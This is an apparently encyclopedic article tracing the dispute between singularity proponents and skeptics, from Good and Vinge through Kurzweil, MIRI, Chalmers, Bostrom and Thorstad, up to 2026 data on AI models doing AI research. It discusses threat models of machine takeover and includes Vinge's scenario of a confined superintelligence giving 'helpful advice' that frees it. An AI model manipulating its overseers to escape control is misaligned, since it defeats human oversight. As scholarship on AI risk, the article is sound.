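# Singularity proponents and AI skeptics: how their dispute has been argued since 2000

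## What the two sides claim and where the dispute began

The technological singularity is a predicted turning point at which technological change outruns human understanding or control. In most versions the cause is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who expect a singularity usually argue that machines able to do research will build better machines, which will in turn build better ones, at an increasing pace. Skeptics doubt that superintelligence or a runaway process of this kind is likely, near, or useful to plan for. Some hold that no computer can think, others that intelligence does not grow in the way the prediction requires, and others that the forecasts rest on too little evidence.

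The dispute took its present form after 2000, when the first organisation devoted to the singularity appeared and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced the idea to general readers. The central argument is about forty years older.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine that could design a better machine. He wrote that an "explosion" would clearly follow and would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

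Six years afterwards, Good (1965) published the version that later writers quote, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century.

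If a machine beats people at everything intellectual, it also beats them at designing machines, and few critics dispute that step. But Good's passage contains no estimate of how hard each further improvement would be, and the speed of the explosion depends on that. The passage also starts from a machine already far above human level. Good addressed that gap by remarking that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

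Good's paper opened by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote the paper tend to drop the opening and the proviso. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also reports that by 1998 Good had come to suspect that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by the machines. Good wrote this in a biographical note for an award ceremony, but it was not read aloud there. Both the hopeful and the fearful wings of the later movement can therefore cite him in support of their views.

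Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to the runaway Good had described. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman; or biology might improve the human brain directly. He did not think governments could prevent this even if all of them feared it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage that somebody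 will want. He also did not expect confinement to work, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He considered human extinction possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome.

Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong, whether because machines cannot have minds or because a single neuron does far more computing than most researchers assumed. He wrote that hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would manage to automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would own very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

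According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) placed the singularity in the mid-2040s and described it as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Kurzweil derived the date from his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology as a whole grows exponentially even while individual technologies level off. He traced the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence fills the universe. Vinge had allowed that the singularity might never come, but Kurzweil wrote of it as humanity's "destiny" and left much less room for that possibility.

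### The Singularity Institute

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's own history, the original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised that somebody would have to solve the problem of making such an AI share humane values.

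Yudkowsky's own account, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), dates the change more exactly, to late 2002, when he went back to the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and worked out what they would really have done. Until then he had believed that if humanity survived long enough, the singularity would happen and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He had argued, as other developers did, that delaying for safety would only let a more careless project win. He now concluded that being the best available project offers no protection, because a design can be better than every rival's and still kill everyone.

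The shift from hastening machine intelligence to warning about it happened in stages. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on the Institute's tax form from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky published a long document on friendliness in June 2001. He wrote that he had noticed the problem by 2001 and had gone on regardless. In 2002 he made safety, which had been one consideration in building the machine, a condition for starting to build it.

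Outsiders soon knew the Singularity Institute for its warnings. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by a charity evaluator whose readers had asked about donating, described the Institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating artificial intelligence. In a statement of its aims, the Institute declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, arguing that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. It warned that a powerful machine indifferent to people might use the scarce resources they need to live for something else, and it dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction. It also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem in need of new insight, a view that set it apart from those who predicted the date of the singularity from progress in hardware.

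MIRI's position has since hardened. It still expects superintelligence, which it once wanted to bring closer, but it now holds that extinction is the default outcome and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the problem of control.

### Why "singularity" meant several things

By 2007, people who used the word "singularity" often meant different things by it. In an essay on MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one for each (MIRI, 2007).

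The accelerating-change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this growth follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which let people predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. The event-horizon school, which follows Vinge, argues that human brains have produced every technology so far, and that once something smarter than a human exists, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, just as nobody can predict a chess champion's moves without playing at the champion's level.

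The intelligence-explosion school descends from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. Its core claim is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, in a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence would trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as a nuclear chain reaction runs away when each fission triggers, on average, more than one further fission. Progress would then surge until it reached physical limits. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM".

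He argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event-horizon school, which says that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, which expects the trend to steepen once faster minds do the designing. Refuting Kurzweil's dates therefore does not refute Good's argument, and evidence for steady exponential growth does not show that an intelligence explosion will happen.

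Yudkowsky's account of the history was weaker. He wrote that Vinge had coined the word and that its original meaning was therefore the event horizon. But Vinge himself quoted an earlier use, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered the essence of the singularity.

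Eden (2016) later wrote *The Singularity Controversy* for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, after several years of conference sessions and an edited volume in which known critics replied to each essay. He concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century predict three things: acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity; a discontinuity, a turning point beyond which human affairs cannot go on as before; and superintelligence.

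The definition is useful because it shows which claims a critic can reject while accepting others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of Eden's examples, accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the next step need not be more important than earlier jumps in complexity. But the quantity that accelerates differs between authors. For Good it was intelligence, for Kurzweil the computing power that a dollar buys, and for the economist Robin Hanson economic growth. A measured rise in one of these is not evidence of a rise in another. Eden's conclusion also depends heavily on the word "careful", which lets him set aside any account that does not fit. He was also a participant in the dispute, and his stated purpose was to refute bad arguments for dismissing concern about AI.

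Eden found agreement on the three features but a deep split over who becomes superintelligent. In one scenario machines do, and the authors mostly fear the result. In the other, people become superintelligent as their biology merges with technology, and they overcome disease and ageing. The authors mostly welcome that outcome. Eden blamed much of the confusion in the press on the use of one word for both scenarios. The split does not match Yudkowsky's division into schools. He illustrated an intelligence explosion with a group of humans who use brain-computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces, and Vinge counted machine minds and enhanced humans as routes to the same event.

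### Two questions that people merge

Fisher and Severini, who call believers in AI transformation "transformationalists", argue that the question of whether AI will transform the world comes logically before the question of whether that would be good, but gets less attention. They give the example of May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a short statement, signed by many prominent researchers, that warned of extinction from AI. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was citing the warnings of scientists and experts as a reason for global governance. The discussion no longer included experts who doubted that AI would ever become so powerful.

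In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), the columnist Matthew Yglesias saw the same merger in the popular contrast between "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well cause human extinction, and "optimists". He argued that most of the supposed optimists cheerfully expect another round of the technology business, with its usual profits and abuses, rather than superintelligence. This was his impression from months of reading and conversation, without a count, but it explains why the two camps so often fail to answer each other.

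Five people who recur in the dispute show how the answers can combine. They are Kurzweil; Yudkowsky; Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information; John Searle, an American philosopher of mind whom Vinge named in 1993 as a leading opponent of machine sapience; and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta.

| | Will AI transform the world? | Would that be good? |
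|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes, through a merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, through an intelligence explosion | No, unless someone first solves the problem of control |
| Floridi | Not through thinking machines, which he finds implausible; ordinary digital technology is already changing how people live | It depends on how people design and use the technology |
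| Searle | Computers are powerful tools, but running a program does not give a machine a mind | No general verdict; he thought it a mistake to fear a computer's motives, since it has none |
| LeCun | Yes, in time, but gradually and not by enlarging today's language models | Yes, because engineers can build such systems to stay under control |

In the table, LeCun is closer to Kurzweil than to Searle on these two questions, yet most people count him among the skeptics because he rejects the idea of a sudden runaway in machine intelligence and the fear of extinction. Searle instead doubts whether a machine understands anything, and a machine without understanding might still do a great deal in the world.

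### How the vocabulary changed

The words moved on while much of the argument stayed where it was.

- 2000s: "Singularity" was the common term. Yudkowsky's institute gave it up in January 2013, for a practical reason. Singularity University had just bought the Institute's annual conference, and MIRI (2013) explained the new name as a way to avoid confusion between the two brands.
- From 2014: "Superintelligence" and "existential risk", a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of human prospects, came to the front with the book *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Fisher and Severini add that some believers avoided the older language because Kurzweil's version sounded mystical.
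- From 2023: After the success of ChatGPT, general debate turned to "AGI", artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The term was not new, and the Institute's mission statement of 2007 already contained it. "P(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, spread in the same period.
- 2026: AI companies now speak of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop, and of "pacing", a deliberate limit on how fast they build them. "Self-improving" had stood in the Institute's mission since 2000.

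## Whether self-improving machines would improve faster and faster

Good's argument left open how hard each further improvement would be. Suppose a machine becomes twice as capable and does research twice as fast. If the next improvement takes the same amount of research as the last one, it arrives in half the time. If it takes four times as much, it arrives in twice the time, and progress slows even though the machine keeps improving.

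Kurzweil argued from the historical record of technology. Later writers, above all the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, reasoned about the feedback loop of self-improvement. An objection to one approach often does not apply to the other.

### Kurzweil's cascade and Modis's S-curve

Kurzweil proposed his law of accelerating returns in a 1999 book. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people misunderstand the future because they expect it to resemble the present.

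The law builds on the S-curve, in which a single technology usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when engineers have used up its potential. Kurzweil holds that engineers then turn to a different technology with more room to grow, and a new S-curve begins. In the 1950s they shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits. By Kurzweil's count, the calculations per second that a dollar buys have grown exponentially through such changes for more than a century. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that the pattern, which he called "a cascade of 'S-curves'", only became clearer with more points.

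So far this claim is about human inventors and doesn't depend on self-improving machines, which Kurzweil added as a later stage. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he noted that computers already worked out many details of their successors' design, and he expected the acceleration to continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression".

His most persistent critic on this point is Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant whose data on turning points in cosmic history Kurzweil had used for a central chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, offered what he considered the simplest objection: every exponential in a real growth process is part of an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, set out the mathematics. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the rate of growth is proportional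 both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Rumours spread this way, because spreading them takes people who know the rumour and people who do not. The formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When it has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by the fraction p/(1 − p). At 1% of the ceiling the gap is about 1%, which real data would hardly reveal. At 13% the gap is 15%, and Modis thinks most observers could then tell the two curves apart.

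Kurzweil wrote of the "knee" of the curve, where exponential growth starts to look explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph, but he accepted the word for the moment when a growing thing begins to affect society seriously. He estimated from US oil production, transistor counts and world population that this moment comes at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. He concluded that growth could then continue by a factor of fourteen at most, too little for a singularity.

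That upper bound is the weak part of the argument. If a curve has not yet visibly bent, its ceiling must be at least several times today's level, but it could be a million times higher. Modis ruled out such a high ceiling with his three examples and a rule of thumb that nothing below a tenth of its final size can matter much to society. In the transistor example, he had himself set the date by which the curve must reach its ceiling.

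Modis agrees with Kurzweil that a new S-curve often follows an old one, but he expects a lull between them about as long as the period of rapid growth. He also argues that the small curves together trace a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, until none were left to find.

In a comment at the end of Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complained that Modis was attacking a position he did not hold. He said he had never claimed that every exponential continues forever, and that his law covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, which excludes two of Modis's examples, car accidents and AIDS deaths. He dismissed the larger S-curve as irrelevant because computing had followed a smooth exponential through several changes of technology. Like Modis, he expected growth to end, but they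 disagreed about when. Kurzweil calculated from physics that computing's ultimate limit was still trillions of times beyond what computers could then do.

Their forecasts have not settled the question. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and concluded that use in the United States would level off at about 72% of the population. In 2012 he wrote that it had reached this ceiling and that he expected about ten years of slow growth before any new rise. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), 68% of American adults were online in 2005, 86% in 2015, 90% in 2019 and 97% in 2026. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Pew surveys adults and Modis counted the whole population, but the period of slow growth he expected did not occur. Fisher and Severini add that Modis had called his forecast notional and had warned that new data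 could change the curve.

He also predicted that transistor counts would grow less than eightfold from their level around 2012, when a large Intel processor had about three billion. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the best circuit of 2022 had 114 billion transistors. Kurzweil was also wrong if the online essay *Halfway to the Singularity* is right. According to the essay, a thousand dollars in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power his trend required, even on his own data.

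Fisher and Severini fault both methods for building in an assumption about whether progress has a limit. An S-curve is a reasonable guess for a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, but the history of technology has no known maximum. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to it has assumed the ceiling he claims to discover, while one who fits an exponential has assumed that no ceiling is within reach.

### The complexity brake

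Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a large brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*Technology Review*, October 2011). They accepted for the sake of argument that hardware would keep improving. But a singularity by 2045 would also need software as capable as a human mind, and they thought nobody could write it without first understanding human thought in detail. They did not expect that understanding to grow exponentially. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each further step takes more work. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They expected that people would still be asking at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

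Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its finished wiring, because the genome has to contain it. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression, and he assigned half of that to the brain. The trillions of connections in an adult brain must therefore come from repeated patterns and from learning. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. His favourite example, which he also used against Modis, is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

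The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's design must be. It is weak evidence of how long scientists will need to understand that design, since a short program can be very hard to understand, and a genome builds a brain only inside a living cell. The planning problem is a single benchmark from one branch of mathematics. But Allen and Greaves also assumed that progress in AI would require a detailed theory of human thought, and that assumption looks weaker now, because engineers built the language models of the 2020s without one, by training large networks on text. This also counts against Kurzweil, who had expected progress to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain.

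### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both expected machines to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether a single project could leave everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky thought self-improving machines could improve faster and faster. His main evidence was human evolution. A few million years of changes to an ape's brain produced a species that can build rockets, so he inferred that a few improvements in basic design can make an enormous difference. He also argued that earlier processes of improvement had left the improver mostly unchanged. The brains that natural selection produced did not redesign natural selection, and scientists have not rewritten their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would not have this limit.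 He concluded that one team's AI might pass a threshold and go from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours, before anyone could copy the team's work.

Hanson doubted that a few deep insights matter so much. He saw intelligence as a large collection of useful pieces of knowledge and skill, which many people accumulate slowly. Inventors trade, imitate one another and leak secrets, so no firm has ever outgrown the rest of the world economy. He expected gains in AI to spread among developers in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that AI systems with different designs might not be able to use each other's improvements.

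Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's scenario but still forecast economic growth faster than any in history. He divided history into periods of roughly steady growth, with a sudden acceleration when farming replaced foraging and another when industry arrived. He calculated that if the next acceleration resembled the earlier ones, the time the world economy takes to double would fall from about fifteen years to between a week and a month.

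Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson could cite a decisive case, because no AI system in 2008 could do research on AI. Yudkowsky reasoned from a mechanism that nobody had observed. Hanson compared it with the past transitions to farming and industry, but machines that do research may differ from both in a way that affects how quickly improvement speeds up.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a machine that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

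1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

These premises imply that there will be AI++. Chalmers gave them loose timeframes, centuries for the first and decades for the others, and made them all conditional on no obstacle, such as a war or a decision to stop, getting in the way.

For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that a computer could in principle emulate the brain, since the brain is a physical system. For the second, he argued that engineers will probably build AI by a method they can extend to produce something cleverer. A programmer can usually improve a program or run it on a better machine, whereas parents cannot extend the method by which they produce human-level intelligence.

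The third premise introduces runaway growth. Chalmers supported it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever designers become more intelligent, they become proportionally better at building intelligent machines. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, 73 generations make a machine a thousand times as intelligent as the first. At one generation a year, that takes 73 years. If each generation also works faster in proportion to its intelligence, an unlimited number of generations would fit into eleven years. The thesis covers how much each generation improves, but the speed of the explosion depends on a separate assumption about how long each generation takes.

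Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the support for the third premise, that rapid growth would follow. Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis was that Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many later generations. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

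A defender can give up the Turing example and keep the thesis, but then needs other evidence for it. The thesis is also stronger than Chalmers needs, because even if returns fell somewhat at every step, machines could still get well past human level before progress became slow.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaced the fixed steps with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

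Optimization power is the amount of design effort spent improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, its optimization power rises with its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that improvement becomes easier as the system becomes smarter, growth is hyperbolic, and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

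In Bostrom's example of the second case, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. The example assumes that the machine at first contributes as much research as its human developers, and that their contribution stays constant while the machine's grows. He did not expect a literal infinity, but he thought the move to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years. At that speed, he argued, one project would probably gain a decisive lead over all others. This is close to Yudkowsky's position in the 2008 debate.

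The ratio is little more than a definition, so the dispute concerns recalcitrance. Bostrom argued that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance had fallen as they improved. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant. Economists estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad also argues that more transistors are not the same as more intelligence, since otherwise computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years.

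Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first computer emulation of a brain would leave room for quick improvements, and an AI that had read little could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large or long-lasting enough to produce superintelligence. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress and have not become superintelligent.

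### Three curves from one starting point

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = c × I^r

I stands for machine intelligence, treated here as a single number, although the AI researcher François Chollet denies that intelligence works like one. The constant c sets the initial speed, and r measures how strongly current intelligence speeds up further improvement. When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. When r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and I becomes infinite after 1/(c(r − 1)) years. Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1, and his case of falling recalcitrance approaches r = 2 as the machine takes over the research.

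With I = 1 at the start and c = 0.1 a year, the model gives these values:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.00 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400.00 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

After two years the slowest and fastest cases differ by about 2%, because for small t, I is approximately 1 + ct + rc²t²/2, so r doesn't affect the initial growth rate and only bends the curve slightly. By the time anyone could measure the bend reliably, the fast case might be only a few years from infinity. The model breaks down at that point, since any real process would reach a limit first.

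Real data were much less informative than the table. There was no agreed unit of intelligence. Budgets and research staff kept growing, so c was not constant, and rising human effort can look just like feedback from the machines. Until the mid-2020s, machines also did very little AI research, so the feedback loop that r describes barely existed and past trends could provide almost no evidence about r.

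Even good data on accelerating growth can lead to wrong predictions. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted past growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population growth did accelerate, with the total rising from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

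### What slows the loop

Thorstad's general objections apply to anyone who expects r to stay above 1, or even close to 1, for long. The best known is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every thirteen years. If AI research behaves the same way, the proportionality thesis fails and recalcitrance rises. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining ideas would be harder for any researcher to find.

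A proponent can accept the evidence that research productivity falls and still expect acceleration, because in a self-improving loop the research effort grows along with the results. In Thorstad's semiconductor figures, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research productivity fell eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling of computing power had also doubled the amount of research being done, research would have grown much faster than the amount needed for the next doubling. Thorstad acknowledges that, for this reason, several economic models of explosive growth include falling research productivity.

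The answer works only if better hardware brings a proportionate increase in research ability, and Thorstad doubts that it does. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. If intelligence responds to computing power in the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This is probably his most damaging point, because it weakens the feedback from research results to further research.

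Its force depends on the scale used to measure improvement, however. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points makes the stronger player's odds about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale measures how much more research a better program could do. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and until they do, his argument is the stronger one. A defender can also point to gains from algorithms, which need no additional hardware.

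Bottlenecks are an objection to Chalmers's claim that AI++ would come soon after AI+. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth does not speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and an AI that designs a better chip in a minute still has to wait for it to be made. A defender can reply that a tenfold speedup would still compress a decade of progress into a year, and that designers would concentrate on the slowest step. Software improvements might also avoid the need for factories. But a fixed bottleneck rules out the most dramatic scenarios, which take only hours or days, unless the machine can make nearly all its progress without the slow step.

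Physical limits prevent any real process from following the third column of the table to infinity. Packing more transistors onto a chip produces heat, factories already cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Kurzweil and Bostrom can accept this, because their predictions require only that the limit be far enough above human intelligence. The human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so it is unlikely to be the most intelligent thing that physics allows, though no one knows how much further a machine could go.

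Thorstad also calls sustained growth of this kind an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence, and he asks for correspondingly strong evidence. Somebody who follows Hanson will set the starting probability higher, since the growth of the world economy has already accelerated sharply more than once. This disagreement explains why one side finds the same slow trends in research much more convincing than the other does. Thorstad says the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial, but his arguments support the weaker conclusion, which he also states, that nobody has yet given good enough reasons to place much confidence in it.

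### Dvorsky and Naam

A person can expect machines to surpass human intelligence and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 2014 the futurist George Dvorsky challenged Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and technologist whom a magazine article had called a "Singularity skeptic". In their exchange, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, both agreed that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, though Naam thought they were much harder to build and further away than enthusiasts believed. His main objection was that being twice as smart as a human would not give a machine the power to make itself infinitely smart.

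He gave three reasons. Many interesting problems in computing are NP-hard, and for these, he said, exponentially more computing power yields something like linear progress. If every additional item in a problem doubles the work, for instance, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. Drug research shows a similar slowdown, which the field calls "Eroom's Law", after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Finally, he argued that corporations are already a kind of superhuman intelligence that works to increase its own abilities, yet none has improved faster and faster.

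Dvorsky suggested that running many processors in parallel could make up for limited speed. That does not answer the first point, because a thousand processors can also handle only about ten more items. A better reply is that engineers seldom need a perfect solution to an NP-hard problem. They use approximations, and nobody has shown that designing a better AI requires anything more exact. The comparison with corporations is also weak, because a firm cannot copy its best employee or make all its employees think faster.

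Naam also argued that "singularity" means division by zero, so people who do not expect anything to become infinite should stop using the word. Kurzweil had already rejected that reading in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, where densities are finite but beyond which an outside observer can hardly see. Dvorsky used the same comparison, then agreed that the term had lost its meaning and that it was time to retire it.

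Dvorsky admitted that he was "still on the fence" about a fast take-off. He feared that even without one, large numbers of specialised programs could do great damage as they competed for resources and acted faster than people could follow. Naam also took such dangers seriously, but he expected defences to improve along with the threats, as spam filters had. In 2026 he returned to the intelligence explosion with measurements of AI research that neither man had in 2014.

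## What measurements of AI research have shown since 2024

When Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 2008, there was no AI-driven research to measure. By 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were both using their own models to develop new ones. Part of the old dispute about feedback became a dispute over data on how much AI speeds up its own development and whether that speedup can keep growing.

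AI companies hold most of the records, choose what to measure and decide what to publish. Two outside groups supply much of the other data: METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

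Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if those ratings overstated the models' part in a project. The share of work done by Claude also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the percentages refer to working time, and Claude finished its 26% instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the other 74%.

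Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. But The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) that human review had become the bottleneck as the amount of code grew. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, argues more generally that greater AI participation in research does not demonstrate recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement requires the improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for making the next.

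### What staff report and what trials find

Researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them are the simplest measure, but they are unreliable. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* (2025) describes a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran with 16 experienced software developers. The developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

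Those tools are now out of date. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models do speed developers up, but the trial method no longer gives a reliable figure. Some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to make that work faster, so the raw results probably understated the benefit.

Anthropic continued to survey its staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), by October employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little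 effort into answering casual polls and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

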